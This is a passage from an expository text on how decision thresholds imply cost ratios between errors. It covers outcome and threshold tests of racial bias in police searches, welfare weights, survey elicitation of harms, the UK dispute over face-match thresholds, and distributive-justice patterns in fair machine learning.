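The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957, compares the success rates of decisions to infer the standard applied to each group. If a bank's black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably held black applicants to a stricter standard, lending only to those who were exceptionally creditworthy. For police searches, the success rate is the hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

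But a hit rate, like an error rate, also depends on cases far from the threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this. In its example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will have a hit rate of 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, though they apply the same standard to everybody.

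Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a threshold test, which estimates the standard itself. They assume that officers judge how likely each stopped driver is to be carrying contraband and search when that probability passes a threshold, which may vary with the driver's race and the police department. They then fit the thresholds and distributions of risk to the recorded search rates and hit rates.

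Those rates alone do not determine the thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures could result from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers or, if risk varies more widely among blue drivers, from thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue. To distinguish between such explanations, the test relies on the assumptions that risk follows a standard type of curve and that each curve's average and spread combine one effect for race and another for the department. With four races and 100 departments, these assumptions reduce the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, few enough to estimate from the 800 observed rates.

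Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. The last column of the table gives the cost ratios implied by their estimated thresholds.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 5.7 |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 6.7 |
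| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 13 |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 16 |

Officers behaved as if, relative to missing contraband, a fruitless search of a black or Hispanic driver mattered less than half as much as one of a white driver. The ratios are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the search threshold for black drivers runs from 3% to 10%, which corresponds to a cost ratio between 9 and 32. But even a ratio of 9 is well above the ratio for white drivers.

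In Raleigh, the threshold test and the outcome test disagreed. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested bias against black drivers, with estimated search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues prefer the threshold test's result, partly because stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search after an officer saw suspected contraband. Such searches find contraband about half the time, so they could raise the hit rate for black drivers without changing the standard officers apply in doubtful cases.

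The statewide gap remained when Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches based on probable cause and excluded those that a driver's probation status may have prompted, though the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for black. To check the test itself, they replaced race with the day of the week and found almost no differences, as expected. But the records do not include the suspected offence. If officers more often suspected black drivers of carrying cocaine and white drivers of carrying marijuana, a lower threshold could reflect the seriousness of the suspected crime. A search may also cost the police less in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. In either case, the cost ratios would really differ, but for a reason other than race.

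In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), Emma Pierson, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made the threshold test much faster by describing risk with two normal curves, as Bakalar and colleagues later did for reviewers. Researchers have since run threshold tests on tens of millions of stops across the United States. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) interprets a lower threshold for one group as taste-based discrimination, Becker's term for a double standard that does not come from differences in estimated risk. Officers who use race to estimate risk engage in statistical discrimination. American law generally forbids this in searches too, but a threshold test does not detect it.

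### Tests with weaker or different assumptions

Goel, who helped devise the threshold test, later criticised it for depending on the exact form of the model. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) propose a test that needs only the search rate and the hit rate. It indicates discrimination when officers search one group more often than another but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches.

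The proof assumes that one group's share of the people at a given level of risk steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. Officers with a single threshold would then search the riskier group more often, and those searches would also succeed more often. If officers search a group more often but those searches succeed less often, they must be applying a lower threshold to that group. By this standard, the North Carolina figures show discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers across the state, but are inconclusive for Asian drivers and for black drivers in Raleigh.

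Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the rest. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

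The assumption is weaker than those of the threshold test, but it fails in the second version of the red and blue drivers example, where risk varies more among blue drivers. There, the test would identify the wrong group as the victims of discrimination. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it gave a result. The test shows which group faces the lower threshold but not how much lower it is, so it cannot supply a cost ratio.

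The same test has produced a null result in academic publishing. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. At equal reviewer scores, the area chairs who make the final decisions accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than papers with one. If the chairs had held these papers to a higher bar, the accepted ones should have done better than other accepted papers, and the rejected ones better than other rejected papers. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 tests, using measures such as citations and the venue where a rejected paper eventually appeared, and found no such pattern after correcting for multiple testing.

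They do not regard this as an exoneration. The acceptance gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors could be identified from a preprint and 0.2 points for the others, which suggests that chairs may have treated prestige as a sign of quality. If prestige is an accurate sign of quality, the weakest accepted papers from both groups will be equally good and outcome tests will find equal thresholds, even though ICLR's double-blind review is supposed to prevent chairs from using prestige.

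Another recent test compares police decisions in daylight and darkness. Officers find it harder to see a person's race after sunset, so a racial gap that shrinks at dusk suggests bias. Earlier researchers ran separate threshold tests for the two conditions. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, object that this lets the estimated risk of each racial group change abruptly at nightfall. Their version keeps each group's distribution of risk the same in both conditions and requires the group's threshold to be no higher in darkness than in daylight. In New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2012, it detected racial disparities that the standard version had missed.

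In a simulation with 50 police precincts, the new test also detected more of the biased ones. It recovered the thresholds less accurately than the standard test, which Yuan and Ye attribute to overfitting by the standard test. But anyone who wants a cost ratio needs an accurate threshold. The simulated data also satisfied both of the new test's assumptions, so the experiment could not show how the test performs when they are false.

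### Welfare weights

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, extend the reversed calculation from errors to people by asking how much a decision maker would have to value each person's welfare for its actual decisions to be the best ones. Suppose a treatment costs the same for everyone. Giving it to someone makes sense only if the person's expected gain, multiplied by a weight for that person's welfare, is at least the cost. The weight of anyone treated must therefore be at least the cost divided by that person's expected gain, and the weight of anyone refused must be at most the cost divided by theirs.

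For example, a city might run a training course that costs 1,000 per place. It admits people from one district who would each gain 500 and turns away people from another who would each gain 2,000. The first group's weight must be at least 2 and the second's at most 0.5, so the city values a given gain at least four times as highly when it goes to someone in the first district. Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as a measure of social power because they show whose interests an algorithm serves, whatever its owner says.

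This requires more information than a cost ratio does. The analyst has to estimate how much each kind of person would gain from the decision by comparing outcomes with and without it, preferably in an experiment. But the method includes benefits that a count of errors leaves out. For example, a bank's cost ratio reflects what a default costs the bank, while welfare weights would depend on how the loan affects the borrower.

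### When the ratio is not a preference

All these calculations assume that the decision maker has accurate beliefs and chooses freely. The doctor in the example starts treating women at a risk of 25% and men at 17%. If the doctor wrongly believes that the men at 17% have a 25% risk, the doctor is applying a cost ratio of 3 to both sexes, and the inferred ratio of 5 for men results from the mistake. Under Gaebler and Goel's definition, a double standard that comes from miscalibrated scores still counts as discrimination, but the remedy is to improve the risk estimates rather than change priorities.

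*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates beliefs from priorities in language models by stating the costs of a false positive and a false negative and having the model report a probability along with its decision. An error must then come from a shift in the model's stated belief or from misapplying the costs. Models without special training fail even at this simple task, so a cost ratio inferred from a model's decisions may differ from the one in its instructions. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) proposes a related check for prediction models, comparing the utility function the designers intended with the one that best explains the model's predictions.

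Limited capacity can also look like a preference. Suppose a platform sends posts to human reviewers, many of whom read English but few of whom read Swahili. It might review English posts with at least a 20% chance of bullying, but Swahili posts only with at least a 50% chance, because its staff can't handle more. The implied ratios are 4 for English and 1 for Swahili, although nobody at the platform thinks bullying in Swahili is less harmful. Kasy and Abebe allow for this by noting that the cost of admitting a student to a college may be the value of the place to the next applicant. The inferred ratio still describes how the platform treats its users, and its decision about how many reviewers to hire for each language may reflect how much it values each group's interests.

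Missing information about earlier decisions is another problem. Police records usually cover only people officers have already encountered or stopped. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) examines racial disparities in the use of force and calculates how much hidden bias in those earlier stages would explain them. A slight bias in whom the police encounter would be enough to explain the disparities, even with no discrimination in stops. This result is about rates of force, not thresholds, and it does not show that officers used force even-handedly.

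Bakalar and colleagues treat a gap in implied thresholds as a reason to investigate. The cause may be too little training data for one group, a missing feature or a badly chosen target, and automatically equalizing the thresholds could hide it. For human reviewers, they cite evidence that incentives can shift the criterion, which helps if a few reviewers are too strict or too lenient. If the whole team errs in the same direction, they recommend examining its guidelines and how the company selects reviewers.

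## Who decides how much worse one error is than the other

A cost ratio worked out from past decisions describes how a decision maker has behaved, which may not be how they should behave. Setting the threshold for a new system, or judging an old one, requires a ratio from another source, such as measured consequences, a clinical guideline, a survey, or an official who picks a number.

### Measured harm and clinical guidelines

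It is easiest to measure how much worse one error is than the other when both have the same kind of consequence. A bank can compare the loss from a default with the interest it loses by rejecting someone who would have repaid, because both are sums of money. Health economists put death, disability and side effects on one scale by counting years of life, adjusted for ill health. But someone still has to decide how many months of nausea equal a month of life, and whose losses count. A bank's accounts leave out the harm a default does to the borrower.

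A clinical guideline that recommends action above a stated risk reflects a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other. The 1.5% threshold for diabetes screening implies that a missed case is about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention lost pay as one cost of screening, and say that a diagnosis helps patients manage effects of diabetes such as heart disease, kidney disease and loss of vision. If an unnecessary test does as much harm as losing half a day's work, the threshold is right when a missed case does as much harm as losing 33 days. Someone who thought a missed case was twice as harmful as that would start screening at about 0.75%. Doctors can check a ratio stated this way against evidence on late diagnosis.

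The 1.5% figure is based on what typically benefits patients. A patient who could lose a job by missing a shift might reasonably want a higher threshold. A doctor can allow for that by explaining the risk and letting the patient choose, but this isn't possible with a court or a content filter.

### Asking people to compare harms

In pretrial detention, a false alarm harms the defendant and a missed case harms a potential victim, and neither harm has a market price. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare the two directly. They asked how long a stay in jail would have to be to harm respondents as much as a burglary, and whether respondents would choose a month in jail or a burglary. Surveys on the cost of crime usually ask for amounts of money, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same injury.

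The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. In the simplified cost matrix for detention, the threshold is the harm of detention divided by the harm of the crime prevented. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, the threshold for detaining someone for a month to prevent one is 100%, so a court would have to be certain that the defendant would otherwise commit it. No risk tool identifies defendants whose probability of offending is close to that threshold. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain forty of them for a month to expect to prevent one such offence.

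Stevenson and Mayson suspect that current practice gives less weight to harm to detainees than to harm to victims. Based on the survey answers, if the violent offences were as bad as an aggravated assault, detaining the highest-risk group would be worthwhile only if a detainee's suffering counted for at most a fortieth of a victim's. Rearrests miss unsolved offences, and if only half of offences led to an arrest, the figure would be a twentieth. The best argument for giving detainees' suffering less weight is that defendants may be to blame for the risk they pose. Stevenson and Mayson reply that American law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishment before trial, though they admit that the intuition is strong.

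The answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime answered much like everyone else. This suggests that the direct harms give no reason for different thresholds by race. But Huq's case for a higher threshold for black suspects depends on harms to families and neighbourhoods, and the survey left out these and other indirect harms. Stevenson and Mayson expect indirect harms on both sides and doubt that including them would change their main result. That seems plausible for the overall level of detention, but the ratio could still differ between groups.

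Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to ask when a punishment is out of proportion to the crime. Their initial results support the view that some crimes routinely lead to sentences far more harmful than the crimes themselves.

Researchers can also ask people how much total benefit they would give up for a more equal distribution. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) polled 136 Americans, chosen to match the census by sex, age and ethnicity, about free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. In the survey's imaginary district, half the residents were Black and half white, and rides for Black residents cost more because they lived farther from the courthouse. Respondents picked their preferred allocation from a chart that showed the options in ascending or descending order at random.

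The vast majority of survey respondents accepted fewer court appearances overall in return for more rides for Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but preferences varied widely within each party. The sample is small and the district is fictional, so the survey is better evidence that people disagree than of which trade-off a real county should choose.

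### Choosing between systems

Someone who cannot name a cost ratio may still be able to choose between two systems. In the bullying example, group A has 1,000 reported posts. With a cutoff of 0.2, the platform wrongly removes 240 posts and misses 40 that are bullying. With a cutoff of 0.5, it wrongly removes 100 and misses 100. A manager who prefers the cutoff of 0.2 accepts 140 more wrongful removals to avoid 60 misses, so the manager must consider a miss at least 140/60, or about 2.3, times as bad as a wrongful removal.

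The next question might be whether the manager prefers the 0.2 cutoff or removing everything, which would mean 600 wrongful removals and no misses. If the manager still prefers 0.2, they consider 360 more wrongful removals worse than 40 misses, so the ratio is at most 9. Together, the two answers put the threshold between 10% and 30%. With more finely graded scores, each further question could halve the remaining range of ratios.

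Researchers call this metric elicitation, because the answers identify the performance measure that a person wants to maximise. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest a similar way to measure how much a policymaker values equal spending between groups. They would show the policymaker a series of comparisons from the specific problem, then choose the weight that best fits the answers. The weight then summarises what the policymaker already thinks about outcomes.

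The method can also show when a single ratio is inadequate. If a manager prefers the 0.2 cutoff in one comparison but later gives answers that imply a ratio below 2.3, the manager may be inconsistent, or may care about something the counts leave out, such as which group's posts the system removes.

### Ratios set by officials

The statistician Richard Berk has built forecasting models for American criminal justice agencies. He asked officials for a cost ratio before training the model, which put their choice on record before anyone saw whom the model would flag.

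Officials more often announce the direction of a change in the cost ratio than the ratio itself. In January 2025, Meta decided to require more confidence before removing posts, which lowered the weight of a missed violation relative to a wrongful removal, but it didn't publish the ratio. Its later figures give only a loose lower limit. By mid-2026, about 91% of its removals on Facebook were correct. If one cutoff had produced all of these removals, fewer than 91% of the posts exactly at the cutoff would have broken the rules, since posts with higher scores are clearer cases. A missed violation would then count for at least roughly a tenth as much as a wrongful removal. The share of correct removals can't show how far the ratio moved, because it also rises when the model improves.

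### The British dispute over face matching

A dispute in the UK involved a face-match threshold that officials raised and then lowered again. British police use software to compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and returns the photographs that score above the threshold. A search is a false positive if it returns other people when the suspect is not in the database, and a false negative if it fails to return a suspect who is in it.

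Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

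The National Physical Laboratory measured the trade-off in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using images of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the database and 3,914 for people who did not. The false match columns give the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a match.

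| Face-match threshold | Correct match returned | False match, everyone | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, false matches were almost a hundred times as common for Black women as for white women. The multiple is imprecise, because the standard error for white women is as large as the estimate, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. At 0.90 there were no false matches for anyone, but the software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

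The Home Office (the British interior ministry) and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. That rate is consistent with the laboratory's results at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large.

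The table also shows when a change in threshold is justified, given how bad each error is relative to the other. Suppose 1,000 searches are for people in the database and 1,000 are for people who are not. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents 25 false matches and loses 16 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a missed match is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false one. For the same number of searches with images of Black women, the change prevents 87 false matches and loses 14 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed match is less than about 6 times as bad. For white women, it prevents one false match and loses 18 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false match is more than 18 times as bad as a missed one.

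At a cost ratio of 3, the better of these two thresholds is therefore 0.85 for Black women and 0.80 for white women, although each error is equally bad in both groups. The same similarity score is weaker evidence of a match for Black women, so the score is miscalibrated. A single threshold protects Black women less than the police's own priorities would require. These ratios are only illustrative, because real searches often use worse photographs and nobody has published the share of suspects who are in the database.

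The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show whether the chiefs were right to reverse their decision. At the 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office reports, the drop would mean about 10,500 fewer searches a month with a potential match, all of which forces counted as lost leads. If a tenth of those searches had included the right person, lowering the threshold again made sense only if a missed match was at least nine times as bad as a false one. If half had, it made sense as long as a missed match was at least as bad as a false one.

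The harm a false match does depends on how the police use it. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check every potential match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. If they always did so, most false matches would only waste some police time. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But a year later, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, according to a summary of the Guardian's coverage in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches. A false match is therefore more harmful than the official safeguards imply, which is a reason to raise the threshold, at least until the checks improve.

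The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm and says that it can run at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups.

### How far disagreement about the ratio matters

People who disagree about a cost ratio may still agree about most cases. In the chemotherapy example, three doctors might think a missed cancer is 2, 4 and 8 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, respectively. Each doubling of the ratio halves the odds of cancer at the treatment threshold.

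| Cost ratio | Threshold | Women treated | Men treated | Cancers missed | Unnecessary courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10 of 34 | 6 of 32 | 8 of 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 20% | 18 of 34 | 10 of 32 | 5 of 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 11% | 24 of 34 | 22 of 32 | 2 of 16 | 32 |

All three doctors would treat the patients with a 50% risk, and none would treat those with a 10% risk. They disagree only about patients whose risk is between 11% and 33%. That range includes 30 of the 66 patients (41% of the women and 50% of the men). Raising the ratio from 4 to 8 adds six women and twelve men to those treated. Applying the same ratio to both sexes can therefore affect one more than the other, depending on how many of its members have risks in the disputed range.

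Setting the ratio too low can also do more harm than setting it too high. A doctor who uses 4 when the right ratio is 8 fails to treat the 18 patients at 17%, which does as much harm as nine unnecessary courses of chemotherapy. If the right ratio is 2, the doctor wrongly treats the 12 patients at 25%, which does as much harm as three. A doctor who thinks 2 and 8 are equally likely should therefore lean towards a ratio above 4.

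Disagreement affects fewer people in the diabetes data. About 76% of White patients have a risk above 1.5%, and about 85% have a risk above 1%, so raising the ratio from 66 to 99 would change the decision for about 9% of them. It would change the decision for at most 7% of Asian patients, since 93% are already above 1.5%. The same check is useful for any system. If few people have risks in the disputed range, better data or calibration will probably do more good than settling the ratio.

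### Whose ratio it is

Clinicians gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for ovarian surgery, which imply that a missed case is anywhere from 19 to 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. When many people have risks in that range, choosing one number can hide real disagreement. Averaging is not neutral, because the result depends on whether one averages the thresholds or the ratios. The two extreme thresholds average 22.5%, while averaging the two extreme ratios gives a threshold of about 9%. The median gives the same rule either way, and at least half the respondents would agree with the resulting decision in any given case. But those who disagree may include most of the people harmed by the errors.

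A common ratio also ignores differences between individuals. Two patients with the same risk of cancer may feel very differently about chemotherapy, and a rule that is best for the average patient can be wrong for both. When either kind of error would harm the same person, the obvious remedy is to let people choose their own ratios. People can't do this when one person's safety depends on another's detention, so someone has to set the ratio for everybody.

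Whoever sets this weighting has power over the people affected. In the police case, the forces that wanted more leads could complain to the council that set the threshold, while people whose custody photographs might produce a false match did not know there was a decision to contest. The data protection regulator did not know either. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said that it had heard about the bias only the previous week, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Stevenson makes a similar complaint about American jails in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, saying that the system values harm to detainees "way, way less" than the harm they might do if released.

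Defenders of cost ratios reply that every threshold implies one, even if no one has discussed it. Bakalar and colleagues prefer to state such choices openly because other methods leave them "implied and obscured in technical choices". Even a refusal to trade one harm against another leads to a threshold. Someone who believes that the state may never detain a responsible adult just to prevent a future crime would set the threshold above 100%. Stevenson and Mayson respect that view, but point out that governments already detain people based on risk, including in immigration cases and psychiatric commitment.

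This reply is a good argument for publishing the ratio, but it doesn't establish who should choose it. Bakalar and colleagues want companies to consult subject experts and people with experience of the harm, and to revisit the decision as systems and ideas of fairness change, but the company still makes the final choice. Publication would let outsiders calculate how many errors of each kind a group can expect and argue for a different number, but no one would have to listen. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statutory framework for facial recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If those standards covered match thresholds, police forces could no longer settle the ratio among themselves.

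## Total utility and its distribution between groups

The argument for equal thresholds assumes that the aim is to minimise total cost, whoever bears it. Before accepting that aim, one has to decide whose costs count and whether it matters how they are distributed.

A bank that earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default refuses anyone whose risk of default is 10% or more. If a repaid loan is worth 2,000 to the borrower, and a default costs the borrower 6,000 in fees, court proceedings and damaged credit, borrowers gain on average from any loan with a default risk below 25%. Adding the two sets of figures gives a break-even risk of about 17%. A rule that minimised the total cost to bank and borrower would therefore approve an applicant with a 14% risk, but the bank would refuse because it counts only its own money.

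### Utility for the people affected

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, keep the decision maker's utility separate from that of the decision subjects. In their framework, anyone who wants to say what a fair division of benefits would be has to make four choices:

1. A utility matrix for the subjects, which gives the value to the person of each combination of decision and true state.
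2. The groups to compare, such as men and women.
3. The people within those groups who have an equal claim to benefit, which might be everyone or only those who need the intervention.
4. A pattern of justice, meaning a rule about how the groups' average utilities should relate to one another.

They discuss four patterns from political philosophy:

- Equality requires the same average utility in every group.
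- Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, picks the decision rule under which the worst-off group does best.
- Prioritarianism maximises a total in which the worst-off group's utility has extra weight.
- Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a stated minimum and allows inequality above it.

The usual parity constraints are all versions of equality, with particular choices of matrix and claim:

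| Parity constraint | Assumed value to the person | People compared |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Every intervention is worth the same, right or wrong | Everyone |
| Equal false negative rates | Every true positive is worth the same amount more than a miss | Positive cases |
| Equal false positive rates | Every false positive differs from a true negative by the same amount | Negative cases |
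| Equal precision | A right intervention differs in value from a wrong one, by the same amount in each group | Those on whom the system acts |

Writing the assumptions out this way makes them easier to dispute. If a bank equalises approval rates between men and women who would repay, it assumes that a loan is worth the same to all of them. It also leaves out the harm a loan does to people who would default.

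Baumann and colleagues give the example of a new cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but causes severe side effects in some. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. The drug therefore benefits patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50%. Both the drug and the treatment for its side effects are expensive, and these costs happen to lead the hospital to the same threshold. Members of a minority group are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them.

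Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat some minority patients who have less than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, refuse the drug to some majority patients who have more than a 50% chance, or both. Treating a minority patient with a 30% chance would raise the average loss from 0.4 years to 0.56. Refusing a majority patient with a 70% chance would raise it from 0.24 years to 0.4. Both groups could end up worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Maximin would keep the hospital's rule, because it already gives the minority the best possible average outcome.

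The utility matrix can also change which group counts as worse off. In the chemotherapy example, where a missed cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the doctor's best rule results in a total harm of 19 for 34 women and 18 for 32 men. The average is 0.56 for both sexes, so they fare equally well by this measure, even though the doctor misses a larger share of cancers in men. In these totals, a treated cancer counts as zero. Suppose instead that a treated cancer is as bad as two unnecessary courses of chemotherapy, and an untreated one as bad as six. The difference is still four, so the threshold is still 20%, but the average harm is now 1.09 for women and 1.00 for men because a larger share of the women have cancer.

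No other choice of patients to treat would lower the women's average, so the doctor could equalise the averages only by adding about 2.8 to the men's total, for instance by giving chemotherapy to men who should not have it. The original rule is best under maximin and prioritarianism, and under sufficientarianism if any rule can reach the minimum. The same is true whenever the decision maker counts the same harms as the subjects do and each group's results depend only on its own threshold, because minimising total cost then gives every group its best possible average. Strict equality is then the only reason to choose a different rule.

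In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) apply similar reasoning to error rates. They train models to minimise the highest group error rate instead of making all the rates equal. No group has a higher error rate under such a model than under an equal-error model of the same type. If equalising the rates gives every group an error rate of 20%, minimising the highest rate gives every group a rate of 20% or less.

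This method is less useful for one kind of error, because a system can bring every group's false negative rate to zero by acting on everyone. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a version that minimises overall error while capping the rate in each group. A high error rate is also an imperfect sign of disadvantage because of infra-marginality.

### The best compromises between two utilities

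When the decision maker and the subjects want different things, a decision rule that benefits one may harm the other. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) measure each rule by the decision maker's average utility and by a fairness score calculated from the average utility of the subjects in each group. They look for Pareto optimal rules, which are those where no other rule improves one of these measures without worsening the other.

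They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule sets a threshold on the probability of a positive case in each group, and that the thresholds may differ between groups. The proof uses the same kind of swap as the 2017 theorem on pretrial detention. If a rule does not use a threshold in some group, changing the decisions at two levels of probability can benefit the decision maker while leaving the group's average utility, and therefore the fairness score, unchanged.

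The earlier theorem covered full equality of certain rates. This theorem also covers partial equality, maximin and the other patterns, and allows any utility matrix for the subjects. However, it handles only one fairness score at a time, which rules out equalised odds, and it assumes that everyone in a group has the same utilities.

The set of best compromises does not depend on how engineers build the system. Someone who knows how risk is distributed within each group can find this set by trying every pair of thresholds, then measure how far an existing system falls short. This could help in the legal search for less discriminatory rules. Wilms and Heitz tried it on census records, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared their thresholds with a published training method that has no access to the protected trait. When that method had to narrow the gap in selection rates,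 it still ended up applying a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, because other features can reveal a person's group.

### Upper limits

A threshold in this theorem can be an upper limit, so that the system acts on people *below* it and passes over those above.

In an example from Wilms and Heitz, the decision maker gains 1 from each true positive and loses 0.5 from each false positive, while the subjects gain 1 and lose 1. They suggest that the subjects' figures could describe a treatment that saves the lives of sick patients but has severe side effects in healthy ones. A clinic with the decision maker's figures would want to treat anyone with at least a 33% chance of being ill, but patients benefit on average only if their chance is above 50%. The average chance of illness is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1, so group 1 benefits more. The fairness score is the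 difference between the two groups' average benefits.

A clinic can narrow this difference by raising group 0's threshold, which spares patients whom the treatment would harm on average. It can also lower group 1's threshold, which harms more of that group's patients. By the time the difference has fallen to 0.18, the clinic treats everyone in group 1 and has a threshold of 42% in group 0. To narrow it further with the least loss of total utility, the clinic would have to start refusing treatment to the patients in group 1 who are *most* likely to be ill.

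Suppose the clinic has to reduce group 1's total benefit by 80. It could refuse 100 patients with a 90% chance of illness, who would have gained 90 − 10 = 80 in total. This would lower the clinic's utility by 90 − 5 = 85. If it instead refused patients with a 60% chance, every 100 would have gained only 60 − 40 = 20, so it would have to refuse 400, which would lower its utility by 160. The clinic loses less by refusing the patients who would have gained most, because each of those refusals lowers the group's average benefit by more.

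In group 1, the clinic treats people who are probably healthy, which harms them on average, and turns away people who are almost certainly ill. This does not help group 0. It shrinks the difference between the groups only by making group 1 worse off, which is an extreme form of levelling down. Under maximin, the clinic would leave group 1's threshold at 33% and move group 0's towards 50%.

When group averages are compared unconditionally, as in this example, upper limits can be optimal only if the subjects' own break-even probability lies between 0 and 1. Demographic parity assumes that every intervention is worth the same to the person, so no such break-even point exists and an ordinary threshold is always best.

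Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) had already shown in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that equal precision can also produce upper limits. In one of their simulations, a bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default, so it would normally lend to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. One group is a tenth the size of the other and has a higher base rate of repayment. The most profitable way to equalise precision is to have 56% of borrowers repay in both groups. More than 56% of the smaller group would repay even if the bank lent to all of them, so the bank has to refuse that group's most reliable applicants.

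They call a rule fair within a group if nobody it selects has a lower probability than anybody it refuses. An upper limit breaks this condition because it refuses people with higher probabilities than everyone it selects. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, says that some constraints meant to promote fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether they are appropriate. Upper limits are a good reason to question such constraints. If a compromise requires an upper limit, the fairness score is probably measuring the wrong thing.

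### Equal ratios, unequal stakes

Two groups can have the same cost ratio, and so the same threshold, even though both kinds of error do more harm in one of them. Adding up net benefit across groups can then mislead, because a true positive counts the same in every group.

Wang and colleagues construct an example with two groups of 100,000 people, half of whom are ill. They measure quality of life on a scale where perfect health is 100.

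| Quality of life | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated | 94 | 79 |
| Ill and untreated | 34 | 34 |
| Healthy and treated | 96 | 97 |
| Healthy and untreated | 100 | 100 |
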